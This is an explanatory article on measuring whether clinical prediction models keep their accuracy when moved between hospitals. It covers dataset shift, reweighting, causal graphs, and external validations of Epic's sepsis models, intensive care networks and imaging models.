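# Measuring whether clinical machine-learning models hold up across hospitals

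## What does it mean for a clinical model to be robust across hospitals?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability that the patient has a certain disease or will suffer a certain harm. Developers usually build one by machine learning, which means fitting the program to the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. Those records often come from a single hospital, but the developers hope the model will be used at many. A model is robust across hospitals if its predictions stay about as good at hospitals that supplied none of the records.

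Suppose a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, has four inputs: the patient's age, the vital signs (heart rate, temperature, blood pressure), whether a clinician ordered a blood test for lactate, and the result of that test. Age, vital signs and lactate describe the patient, but the order reflects the clinician's worry after seeing the patient.

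The decision to order a test can itself help predict a patient's outcome. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 common laboratory tests in all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of the tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with the odds of surviving three years, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests on which they compared the two, the timing of orders predicted survival more accurately than the results did. Jeanselme, Peek and colleagues (2022), in *DeepJoint*, call this trace of staff judgement "clinical presence". For instance, staff may test less often once they think a patient is improving, or order a second test when the first is inconclusive.

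Hospitals differ in when they order tests. One emergency department orders lactate only for patients who look ill, while another includes it in the standard blood tests for everybody. A lactate order therefore reflects concern about the patient only in the first department, and a model built there will tend to score the second department's patients too high.

### What counts as good performance

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 40% of the patients given a 40% risk have the outcome. Net benefit measures how useful the predictions are for deciding when to act.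 It adds up the true alarms and subtracts the false ones, giving false alarms a weight that depends on the risk at which clinicians would act. Clinicians who act at a 10% risk accept nine false alarms for each real case, so each false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a true one.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, 10 of whom have sepsis. The model gives 20 patients a risk of 30%, and six of them have sepsis. It gives the other 80 a risk of 5%, and four of them have sepsis. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.72, counting ties as half. With a threshold of 10%, the alarm sounds for 20 patients, and the net benefit is (6 − 14/9)/100, or about 0.044. This is equivalent to detecting 4.4 sepsis cases per 100 patients with no false alarms.

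Tripling every score, to 90% and 15%, doesn't change how the patients are ranked, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC would still see 0.72 and not notice the change. But the predicted risks are now three times too high, the alarm sounds for all 100 patients, and the net benefit is (10 − 90/9)/100, which is zero.

### Dataset shift and its sources

An environment is a setting that generates data in its own way, here usually a hospital. The joint distribution P(X,Y) is the frequency of every combination of a patient's inputs X and outcome Y in that environment. Dataset shift is a difference in P(X,Y) between the data on which developers built a model and the data on which clinicians use it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, uses the term only for mismatches that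 make a model underperform. The wider sense is more useful for testing, because any two hospitals differ somehow and the hard part is finding out which differences do harm.

The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y|X) = P(Y)\,P(X|Y)$$

Machine-learning researchers name shifts after the factor that changes. In the scheme that Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) set out in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, covariate shift changes P(X), the distribution of inputs, but not P(Y|X), the chance of the outcome given the inputs. Concept shift changes P(Y|X) but not P(X). Label shift changes P(Y), how common the outcome is, but not P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs among patients with the outcome and among those without it. Butler and colleagues think that several factors usually change at once in healthcare, and *A Unified Framework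 on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) drops the requirement that the other factor stay fixed.

These names for shifts describe how the data differ between hospitals. Anyone who has to address a shift also needs to know its source, which can be differences in the patients, how common the disease is, clinical practice, measurement and coding, or the definition of the outcome.

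The most obvious reason a model might perform differently at another hospital is that the patients are different. A hospital's case mix (the ages, illnesses and severity of the people it treats) depends on its location and who refers patients to it. Finlayson and colleagues, in the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, cite a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes whose AUROC fell from 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data to 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. Case mix is a likely explanation, though two such hospitals probably also differ in how they treat patients and keep records.

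Differences in disease frequency between hospitals can make a model's predictions wrong even if the disease looks the same everywhere. Suppose a pattern of vital signs is four times as common in patients with sepsis as in patients without it. At a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a patient with the pattern has a 31% chance of having it. At a hospital where 5% do, the chance is 17%, but a model trained at the first hospital would still predict 31%. Wan and colleagues write that the conventional remedy is to adjust the model's baseline to the local frequency, but an accurate local figure is hard to get in practice. Finlayson and colleagues cite a real case in which researchers trained pneumonia detectors on pooled chest X-rays from hospitals with different rates of pneumonia, and the detectors still failed to generalise to outside hospitals with other rates.

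Clinical practice includes treating patients as well as ordering tests such as lactate. Butler and colleagues give a hypothetical example with donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. If a clinic prescribes it late, most of the patients who get it are close to severe dementia, so a model trained on that clinic's data treats a prescription as a bad sign. At a clinic that prescribes at the first symptoms, the same prescription means much less. Smaller habits, such as marking skin lesions with a surgical pen, can also affect a model's performance. Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial melanoma detector on the same lesions with and without pen marks, so differences between patients could not affect the comparison. The detector's specificity (the share of harmless lesions it classifies as harmless) differed by up to 40%, according to the *Supplement*.

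Measurement and coding can change even when patients and medical practice stay the same. One model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs suddenly became less accurate. Nestor and colleagues, whose work Finlayson and colleagues summarise, traced the drop to a switch in record software from CareVue to MetaVision, which stored the same measurements slightly differently. The model worked across both systems once they had modified its inputs, which is decent evidence that they had found the right cause. Similarly, when American insurers moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, one in six diagnostic categories abruptly rose or fell in frequency by more than 20%.

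The definition of the outcome can also change. The Sepsis-2 criteria were based on signs of inflammation, while their successor, Sepsis-3, is based on organ failure, so a model that predicts the older label identifies a different group of patients. Payment rules can affect who receives a label, too. After the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while reported mortality among patients with a sepsis diagnosis fell. This is what one would expect if hospitals had begun to apply the label to milder cases, but someone looking only at P(Y) would have concluded that sepsis itself had become much more common.

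In real hospitals, these sources of shift occur together. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports shifts from demographics, type of hospital, route of admission and laboratory assays in data on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. A change in one source can also alter how an input relates to the outcome. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert, made by the record-software company Epic Systems, because it was raising false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chairs the committee that made the decision, explain that the pandemic had changed which patients were in the hospital, and this changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

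### Why a held-out split cannot reveal a shift

Developers normally test a model by fitting it to a random part of their patient data and scoring it on the rest. This detects overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its training data, but it cannot detect a shift between hospitals, because a random split gives both parts the same distribution. If the hospital's clinicians order lactate tests only for patients who worry them, they did so for patients in both parts, so a model that relies heavily on whether the test was ordered looks as good in testing as it did in training.

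Cross-validation repeats the split several times, and the bootstrap redraws the sample at random. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) point out in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that both methods evaluate a model only on the distribution its data came from. More data from the same hospital gives a more precise estimate of that hospital's P(X,Y) but no information about any other hospital's.

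Clinical researchers distinguish reproducibility from transportability. As Wan and colleagues describe the terms, a model is reproducible if it is valid in new patients from the same population, and transportable if it is valid in a different but related population or when data are collected differently. A held-out split tests reproducibility, but testing transportability requires external validation, in which investigators run the finished model, unchanged, on patients from a source the developers did not use. Even then, part of any difference in performance is noise. When Wan and colleagues drew 1,000 simulated test datasets from the same population they had used for training, the error still varied between datasets.

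### Reweighting

External datasets are expensive, so researchers may try to estimate a model's performance elsewhere from the records they already have. The simplest method is reweighting, which gives each patient a weight so that one hospital's data resemble another population.

A model's overall error can differ between hospitals even if its error rate in each patient group is the same, because the mix of patients differs. Suppose that 30% of the patients at hospital A are elderly, and that the model errs on 20% of the elderly and 5% of everyone else. Its overall error is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%. At hospital B, 60% of the patients are elderly. If the error rates in the two groups hold, the overall error there will be 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%. An analyst can get the same figure from A's individual records by giving each elderly patient a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2 and each other patient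 a weight of 0.4/0.7, about 0.57. In 1,000 records from A, the 60 errors on elderly patients then count as 120 and the 35 errors on the rest count as 20, which makes 140 per 1,000.

With many characteristics x, a patient's weight is P_B(x)/P_A(x), the frequency of such patients at B divided by their frequency at A. *Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) notes that methods of this kind typically need a representative sample of inputs from the target hospital, though not the outcomes.

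Reweighting gives the right estimate only under two conditions. One is overlap, which means that every kind of patient or event at B must also occur in A's data. If A admits no children, reweighting its records cannot show how the model performs on children. If A has only three patients of a kind that is common at B, much of the estimate will depend on those three. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an emergency department, whose data cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care because some intensive care events never occur in an emergency department.

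The other condition is that the model's error rate within each group is the same at both hospitals. If B's elderly patients are frailer than A's and the model errs on 25% of them, the true error at B is 17% rather than the estimated 14%, and no one could detect this from A's data. Wan and colleagues found this problem when studying sleep apnoea. They selected people from the general population who matched sleep-clinic patients on every measured characteristic, but prediction performance in the two groups still differed because the records did not contain everything that leads a doctor to refer someone to a sleep clinic. Butler and colleagues give a fictional example in which the condition is broken for a different reason. A sepsis model fails at a second hospital because the monitors there would give different readings for the same patient. Reweighting the data barely improves performance,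 but recalibrating the measurements fixes the problem.

### How to read a causal graph

Whether error rates within groups will hold depends on how the data came about, and the distributions alone do not settle that. P(Y|X) may differ between two hospitals because the disease process differs, because some unrecorded common cause is more frequent at one of them, or because they select patients differently. All three can look the same in the data and call for different remedies, as Butler and colleagues stress. A causal graph is a way of writing down which explanation one has in mind. For the sepsis model it might contain these arrows:

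- age → sepsis
- sepsis → vital signs
- sepsis → lactate in the blood
- age and vital signs → test ordered
- test ordered and lactate in the blood → result in the record
- [hospital] → test ordered

An arrow from one variable to another is a claim that changing the first, with everything else held constant, would change the probabilities of the second. A missing arrow is also a claim, and often a stronger one. For example, leaving out an arrow from sepsis directly to the order assumes that clinicians react to sepsis only through the patient's age and vital signs. "Hospital" is in brackets because it labels the environment and has no probability of its own. Published graphs often draw it as a square. An arrow from "Hospital" marks a variable whose dependence on its other causes may vary between hospitals.

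In this graph, only P(test ordered | age, vital signs) differs between hospitals, while the patients' ages and the effect of sepsis on the body are the same. Stress tests on one hospital's data depend on being able to isolate a factor like this. Adding a single arrow can change this conclusion. If the hospitals use different monitors, "hospital" also points to vital signs, and those readings are no longer a stable input.

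Two variables can also be associated through a chain of arrows, even if some of the arrows point backward along it. Subbaswamy and Saria imagine a hospital that screens for meningitis using blood pressure and prescriptions of beta blockers, both of which are in its records. Meningitis and beta blockers both lower blood pressure. Smoking, which the records omit, raises the risk of meningitis and also causes heart disease, for which doctors prescribe beta blockers. Two paths therefore connect the prescription with meningitis. The path through blood pressure is stable because the drug acts on the body in the same way everywhere, so a low reading is weaker evidence of meningitis in a patient who takes it. The path through smoking depends on how readily the local doctors prescribe the drug. A model with both inputs will use both paths.

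Removing the prescription from the model does not solve this problem, because the drug still affects blood pressure, and removing blood pressure too leaves nothing to predict with. Subbaswamy and Saria instead estimate the blood pressure the patient would have had without the drug and use that. This works only if the causal graph is right, and Butler and colleagues concede that graphs of real systems are often incomplete or wrong.

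### Three questions about one model

People who ask whether a model holds up across hospitals may want to know how well it will perform at a specific hospital, how well it performs on average across many hospitals, or how badly it could perform if conditions changed in some plausible way.

The age example gives three different error rates, even if the rate within each age group stays the same: 14% at hospital B, 11.75% averaged over A and B with equal weight, and 17% in the worst case if the share of elderly patients could plausibly reach 80%.

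Forecasting performance at a named hospital requires data from that hospital, or enough facts about it to reweight data from another. An average requires a fair sample of hospitals and a decision on whether large ones count for more, and it may not match the performance at any of them. A buyer at hospital B who relied on the 11.75% average would expect the model to perform better than it does there. The worst case can be estimated from a single hospital if its data contain enough variation, but the estimate depends on which changes are assumed to be plausible. If the elderly share is capped at 60%, for example, the worst case is 14% again. The worst case is also not a forecast, since the bad conditions may never arise.

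These are easy to confuse, partly because of the word "robust". Subbaswamy and colleagues use it for performance under the worst shift of a stated kind, whereas a clinician may well take it to mean that the model will work at her own hospital. External validation at several hospitals measures average performance and performance at each hospital that took part. It may reveal little about the next hospital if the datasets are too alike, or if nobody can fully describe how they differ, which Subbaswamy and colleagues see as the main limitation of the usual practice. For example, results from ten hospitals that all order lactate sparingly could show a reassuring average and a narrow spread even if the model would perform poorly at an eleventh that orders it for everyone.

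## How much does performance change when a model moves to another hospital?

In published tests, a clinical model's AUROC at a new hospital ranges from about the same as before to roughly 0.2 lower. A drop of 0.2 would take a model that ranks patients well from 0.88 to 0.68, more than halfway to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Researchers report AUROC far more often than calibration, so there is much less evidence on whether the predicted risks stay accurate.

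### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known case is the sepsis alert that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off in 2020. Epic released the model behind the alert in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a regression formula with fixed coefficients, so every hospital received the same version. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from tests at three sites.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 Michigan patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6 on a scale from 0 to 100, the model raised alarms in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It also added little to clinicians' own judgment, since only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the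 model and had not received timely antibiotics.

The Michigan study differed from Epic's own tests in how it defined sepsis as well as in where it took place. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The Michigan team used surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, along with diagnostic codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. An unknown part of the gap between 0.63 and 0.76 therefore comes from the different definitions of sepsis.

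Lyons and colleagues (2023) largely avoided this problem by testing the model at nine hospitals in one network, on more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Differences among those hospitals are hard to attribute to different definitions used by different research teams. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. Lyons and colleagues think sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other illnesses in very sick patients.

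They later supplied the AUROC for each of the nine hospitals for a meta-analysis. The values ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The two hospitals with sepsis in about 12% of encounters had the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56. The two with the least sepsis, 4.0% and 4.8%, both had the highest, 0.72. The pattern is less consistent among the other hospitals. One with a sepsis rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of 0.60, while another with 8.2% had 0.70. Each hospital contributed more than 33,000 encounters, so chance explains very little of this variation.

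The meta-analysis came from Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, gathered 22 external studies of Epic's prediction tools, with more than 2.3 million patients. Their abstract counts 34 sites and their results section 40. The figures for six of the tools, all from Patel and colleagues, are:

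| Epic tool | Epic's own AUROC | External AUROC (pooled, if several results) | Lowest and highest external result | Number of external results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 11 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 15 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 7 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 2 |
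| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | – | 1 |

Nine of the eleven results behind the pooled sepsis figure come from Lyons and colleagues' network and the other two from Michigan, so the figure has a narrower base than the size of the review suggests. The figure's 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, describes the uncertainty about the average, and a prediction interval for a new hospital would be wider. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites earlier validations of the same model by other researchers, with AUROCs that ranged well beyond that confidence interval, from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83.

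The deterioration index did about as well on average as Epic had claimed, but its AUROC varied widely, from 0.72 to 0.85, across seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system.

Some of the low numbers in the table come from studies that moved the model to a different kind of patient as well as to a different place, so they don't show the effect of changing hospitals alone. The 0.63 for deterioration comes from 500 patients with COVID-19, and the 0.51 for readmission comes from 467 patients receiving antibiotics by drip outside hospital. Two of the three end-of-life studies included only cancer patients. The third, of 215,731 older adults, had the highest AUROC of the three.

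Most of the 22 studies did not report calibration. In a separate test of Epic's opioid risk score at three large health systems, Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.815 but poor calibration. The score underestimated the risk of patients who went on to have the outcome.

### The second version of the sepsis model

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that, according to an Epic spokesperson, the Northwell review mostly covered first-generation models. Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022, a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees. Each hospital can refit it to its own past patients before switching it on, which the first version did not allow.

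Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems after each had done this. The AUROC was 0.82 at the University of Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 0.92 at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86.

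The first version ran silently on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across health systems, even though the formula, the definition of sepsis and the method were the same throughout. That consistency may make this the cleanest evidence on the old model. At the best health system, the model did as well as Epic had claimed.

The new version was better at every site, but its scores were not comparable across sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need to alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would catch far fewer cases. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The figures exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

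All four health systems had tuned the model, so Wong and colleagues could not say how it performs without tuning. Their results are evidence that Epic's method of building a sepsis model works in several places, but not that one finished model would work in all of them. A hospital with too few past patients to refit the model cannot assume it will perform as well there.

The AUROC also depends on how researchers define sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy of the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts system of nine hospitals, without showing clinicians the scores. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.89 with the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 with one based on Medicare's quality measure, and 0.85 with the definition used for national surveillance. It varied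 less by type of hospital. Under Sepsis-3, it was 0.88 at the academic centres, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the small rural-type hospitals that Medicare calls "critical access".

The choice of patients had an even larger effect. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. A model can easily rank a septic patient above someone with a sprained ankle, so including many minor visits raises any sepsis model's AUROC. The mix of patients probably also explains some of the variation among Wong and colleagues' four sites. The median stay was about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROCs were highest, and about a day at the other two.

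Dutta and colleagues also checked how well the model did before clinicians had acted. When they kept only the predictions from before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. In a similar check by Wong and colleagues, the AUROC fell by at most 0.02. The contrast could arise because the two teams ran the check differently, or because lactate orders reveal more about a patient at some hospitals than at others.

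### Intensive care

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) ran the most systematic test of how models perform when moved between hospitals. They used 334,812 intensive care stays from four open data sources: one hospital each in the Netherlands (AUMCdb), Switzerland (HiRID) and the United States (MIMIC), and a database of 208 US hospitals (eICU). After converting the records to a common format with 52 inputs, they trained neural networks on each source to predict death, acute kidney injury or sepsis. They tested each network on unseen patients from its own source and on patients from the other three.

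The AUROCs for kidney injury were as follows. Figures in bold are for networks tested on their own source.

| Trained on | Tested on AUMCdb | Tested on HiRID | Tested on eICU | Tested on MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | **0.885** | 0.645 | 0.675 | 0.766 |
| HiRID | 0.704 | **0.826** | 0.640 | 0.641 |
| eICU | 0.866 | 0.707 | **0.875** | 0.848 |
| MIMIC | 0.884 | 0.709 | 0.842 | **0.876** |
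| The three other sources, pooled | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |

The Dutch network's AUROC fell from 0.885 on Dutch patients to 0.675 in the American database, a drop of 0.21 (the abstract gives 0.200). Transfer in the other direction was much better. On the Dutch patients, the eICU network scored 0.866 and the MIMIC network 0.884, almost the same as the Dutch network. The larger American training sets may have helped, but size can't be the whole explanation, because no outside network scored above 0.709 on the Swiss patients, while a Swiss network reached 0.826.

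The falls were smaller for death (at most 0.13 with the same type of network) and almost as large for sepsis (up to 0.19). The sepsis figures are harder to interpret because the sepsis label differed between data sources. The Swiss data and eICU had little or no usable information on microbiological cultures, so the researchers identified suspected infection there from antibiotics alone. In the other two sources, they also required a culture.

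Comparing a model only with its own past performance can also hide how far it falls short of a locally trained one. The eICU sepsis network scored 0.741 on eICU patients and 0.764 on MIMIC patients, but a network trained on MIMIC patients reached 0.816 there. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend that researchers with enough data train a local model for comparison whenever they validate someone else's.

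They also tested whether training on several sources helps. For sepsis, at each of the four destinations, a network trained on the other three sources combined beat every network trained on only one of them, and it came within 0.01 to 0.04 of a locally trained network. For kidney injury, the pooled network was slightly worse than the best single-source network each time. Pooling was still the safer choice, since nobody can know in advance which single source will work best. It did not fix calibration, and the pooled networks often overestimated risk.

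Adding outside data to local data could also help. The sepsis AUROC on the Dutch patients rose from 0.753 when the model was trained only on Dutch data to 0.808 when it was trained on all four sources.

Researchers have designed training methods to make models generalise, for instance by penalising a network whose errors differ between hospitals or by giving more weight to the hospital where it does worst. Rockenschaub and colleagues tried five of these methods, and none consistently beat ordinary training on the pooled data. The method that penalises unequal errors raised the kidney-injury AUROC on the Swiss patients from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it on eICU from 0.804 to 0.656. The method that gives more weight to the worst hospital helped in two of the 12 comparisons and did no significant harm in any. The researchers acknowledge that three training sources may be too few for such methods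 to learn what hospitals have in common.

A Dutch study traced much of a drop in performance to one group of patients. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 44,837 patients at three hospitals to predict who would return to intensive care or die within a week of leaving it. On patients at the Amsterdam university hospital, a locally trained model had an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.697 and 0.705 for models trained at the two other hospitals and 0.711 for a model trained on data from both.

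One of those two hospitals, in Rotterdam, does no heart surgery, while heart surgery patients are a large group at the university hospital in Amsterdam. Among the Amsterdam patients who had not had heart surgery, the imported models' AUROCs were only 0.01 to 0.02 below the local model's. Most of the local model's advantage disappeared because its own AUROC was lower in this group, at 0.681, not because the imported models did better.

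Calibration was worst among the heart surgery patients. At the university hospital, 2.2% of them were readmitted or died within a week, but the imported models predicted between 6.0% and 8.5%. The error was much smaller for other patients, so applying the same correction to everyone would not have fixed it.

Some outcomes depend on the hospital as much as on the patient. The Dynamic Criticality Index predicts whether a hospitalized child will need intensive care in the coming hours. It had worked very well on independent data from many institutions, but *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* found that it did substantially worse at a single new hospital. When the researchers rebuilt the model there with the same method and inputs, performance was excellent again. They suspect the original model did worse because a child's place of care depends on each hospital's free beds,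 staffing and protocols.

The kind of model may matter too. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compares transfers between a European university hospital and MIMIC, and reports that simple models such as logistic regression kept their performance more reliably than boosted trees and neural networks, which often fitted local patterns. In contrast, Epic's simple first version performed poorly at other hospitals and its more complex second version did better, but only the second was tuned locally.

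### Medical images

Models that read images can also perform worse at a new hospital than models tested where they were trained, even though a lung looks much the same in any city. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. This is the study behind the failed pneumonia detectors that Finlayson and colleagues cite.

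Zech and colleagues also found that a network could tell which hospital system had taken an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. About a third of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so recognising the hospital would greatly help a network predict the diagnosis. That shortcut doesn't help with X-rays from Indiana. Pooling data from several hospitals created the shortcut, although pooling had helped in intensive care.

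Developers now often start from foundation models, large networks that have already learned general features from huge collections of images. These models have not removed the problem in pathology, where laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten public models and found that all of them strongly encoded the medical centre a slide came from. Only one encoded the biology of the tissue more strongly than the centre, and then only slightly. When cancer classifiers built on these models made mistakes, they tended to confuse a slide with slides of other cancers from the same centre. These findings are evidence of a weakness, but they don't measure how much accuracy a hospital would lose.

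### Models that held up

Some models have performed well across hospitals. *Multicenter Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Surgical Transfusion Risk at 45 US Hospitals* (Lou et al., 2025) reports a median AUROC of 0.929 for S-PATH, which predicts whether a patient will need a blood transfusion during surgery. The middle half of the hospitals had AUROCs between 0.915 and 0.946, but a few of those in the lowest quarter could have had poor results. Even so, the study covered several times as many hospitals as most of the studies that found a failure.

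Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Sepsis Watch, a sepsis model from Duke University's health system, on about 205,000 emergency department encounters at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites, which shows that a sepsis model can work well in a setting quite unlike the one it came from. The first Epic model did far worse everywhere, but comparing the two isn't fair because emergency departments see many patients who plainly don't have sepsis. Mass General Brigham's results show how much such patients can raise an AUROC.

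Epic's model for predicting death in intensive care had an AUROC of 0.89 among 63,775 patients at the Mayo Clinic, close to Epic's own figure of 0.90. Some evidence from the 208 hospitals in the eICU database also shows models holding up. Rockenschaub and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues, who grouped those hospitals by region of the United States and found that ordinary models already generalised well from one region to another. A later team also had trouble finding hospitals in the database where models failed. With so many hospitals in the training data, at least one nearly always resembles the test hospital.

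### What separates the two groups

Local fitting is the most consistent difference between the models that performed well and those that didn't. The second Epic model, the rebuilt paediatric model and the locally trained intensive care networks all did better than models that hospitals adopted unchanged. But local fitting isn't essential. The MIMIC kidney-injury network worked on Dutch patients who weren't in its training data, and Epic's deterioration index matched its advertised average.

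Performance also seems to depend on how similar the two hospitals' patients are, as the results for heart surgery patients in Amsterdam and very sick patients in Lyons and colleagues' network suggest. A large and varied training set is more likely to include patients like those at the next hospital.

The outcome a model predicts and the inputs it uses may be just as important. Death is the same event everywhere, but sepsis depends on the definition used, and a child's transfer to intensive care depends partly on whether a bed is free. The first Epic model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which Wong and colleagues think may have contributed to its poor results. S-PATH doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because it predicts transfusions, and clinicians at some hospitals give them more readily than at others. The type of operation may predict transfusion well enough to outweigh such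 differences.

These studies cannot show which factor matters most, because the successful and unsuccessful models differ in the outcomes they predict, their patients, their inputs and the amount of local fitting. Almost nobody has varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

### Publication and selection bias

The published studies probably don't represent what typically happens when hospitals adopt models. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results or to report a low AUROC. Their review excluded papers that didn't report an AUROC, so its averages may be too high. Published results could also be biased toward failure, because a paper showing that a product used in hundreds of hospitals fails is more striking than one confirming that it works. Researchers may also choose to test a model because clinicians already distrust it.

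Results may also depend on who runs the test. Epic's own figures for its sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models were clearly higher than the pooled figures from external tests. Researchers from the universities that developed S-PATH and Sepsis Watch took part in the favourable tests of those models. Their results may still be correct, but confirmation by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence.

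Study design also affects average reported performance. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems*, a systematic review of models and scores that predict death in intensive care, reports higher pooled AUROCs in single-centre datasets than in multicentre ones. Many of the single-centre studies tested their models only on patients from the same hospital. An average across the whole literature would therefore overestimate how well a model performs at a new hospital.

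A model already in use can also affect the outcome it is tested against. An alert may prompt a clinician to order cultures and antibiotics, which researchers use to help identify sepsis under Sepsis-3, so the alert itself can lead to a patient being counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study of the second Epic model. They found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, and all four health systems had already been using the earlier alert, so the new model's effect was probably small.

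The hospitals in these studies are also unusual in having staff who can extract the data and time to write up the results. All four open intensive care data sources are in Europe or the United States. Epic says 731 hospitals were using the second sepsis model by August 2025, but the two large tests of it covered only 18 hospitals in five health systems. All five systems had enough past patients to refit the model before using it.

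## How is performance measured over several hospitals?

Researchers can't tell from a single AUROC at one new hospital whether a model will perform better or worse at the next. They need results from several hospitals and a way to separate real differences between them from chance. Even then, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, good results elsewhere don't justify calling a model "externally valid", and researchers should instead keep measuring its performance in many places and over time.

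### Later patients and other hospitals

In temporal validation, researchers test the finished model on patients the same hospital treated later. This is the easiest test to arrange because the hospital already has the records, and it can catch changes over time, such as a switch to new record software. But mostly the same doctors order the same tests from the same laboratory, so a good result is weak evidence that the model will work at other hospitals.

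Geographic validation tests a model at a different hospital. One test can show that the model can fail, as Michigan's test of the first Epic sepsis model did, or that it works in at least one other place, but it can't show how much performance varies between hospitals. The choice of hospital also matters. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) says that most external validations use data that researchers already had or could easily collect locally. It recommends stating how closely the new patients resemble the original ones, because success with very similar patients is evidence of reproducibility, not transportability.

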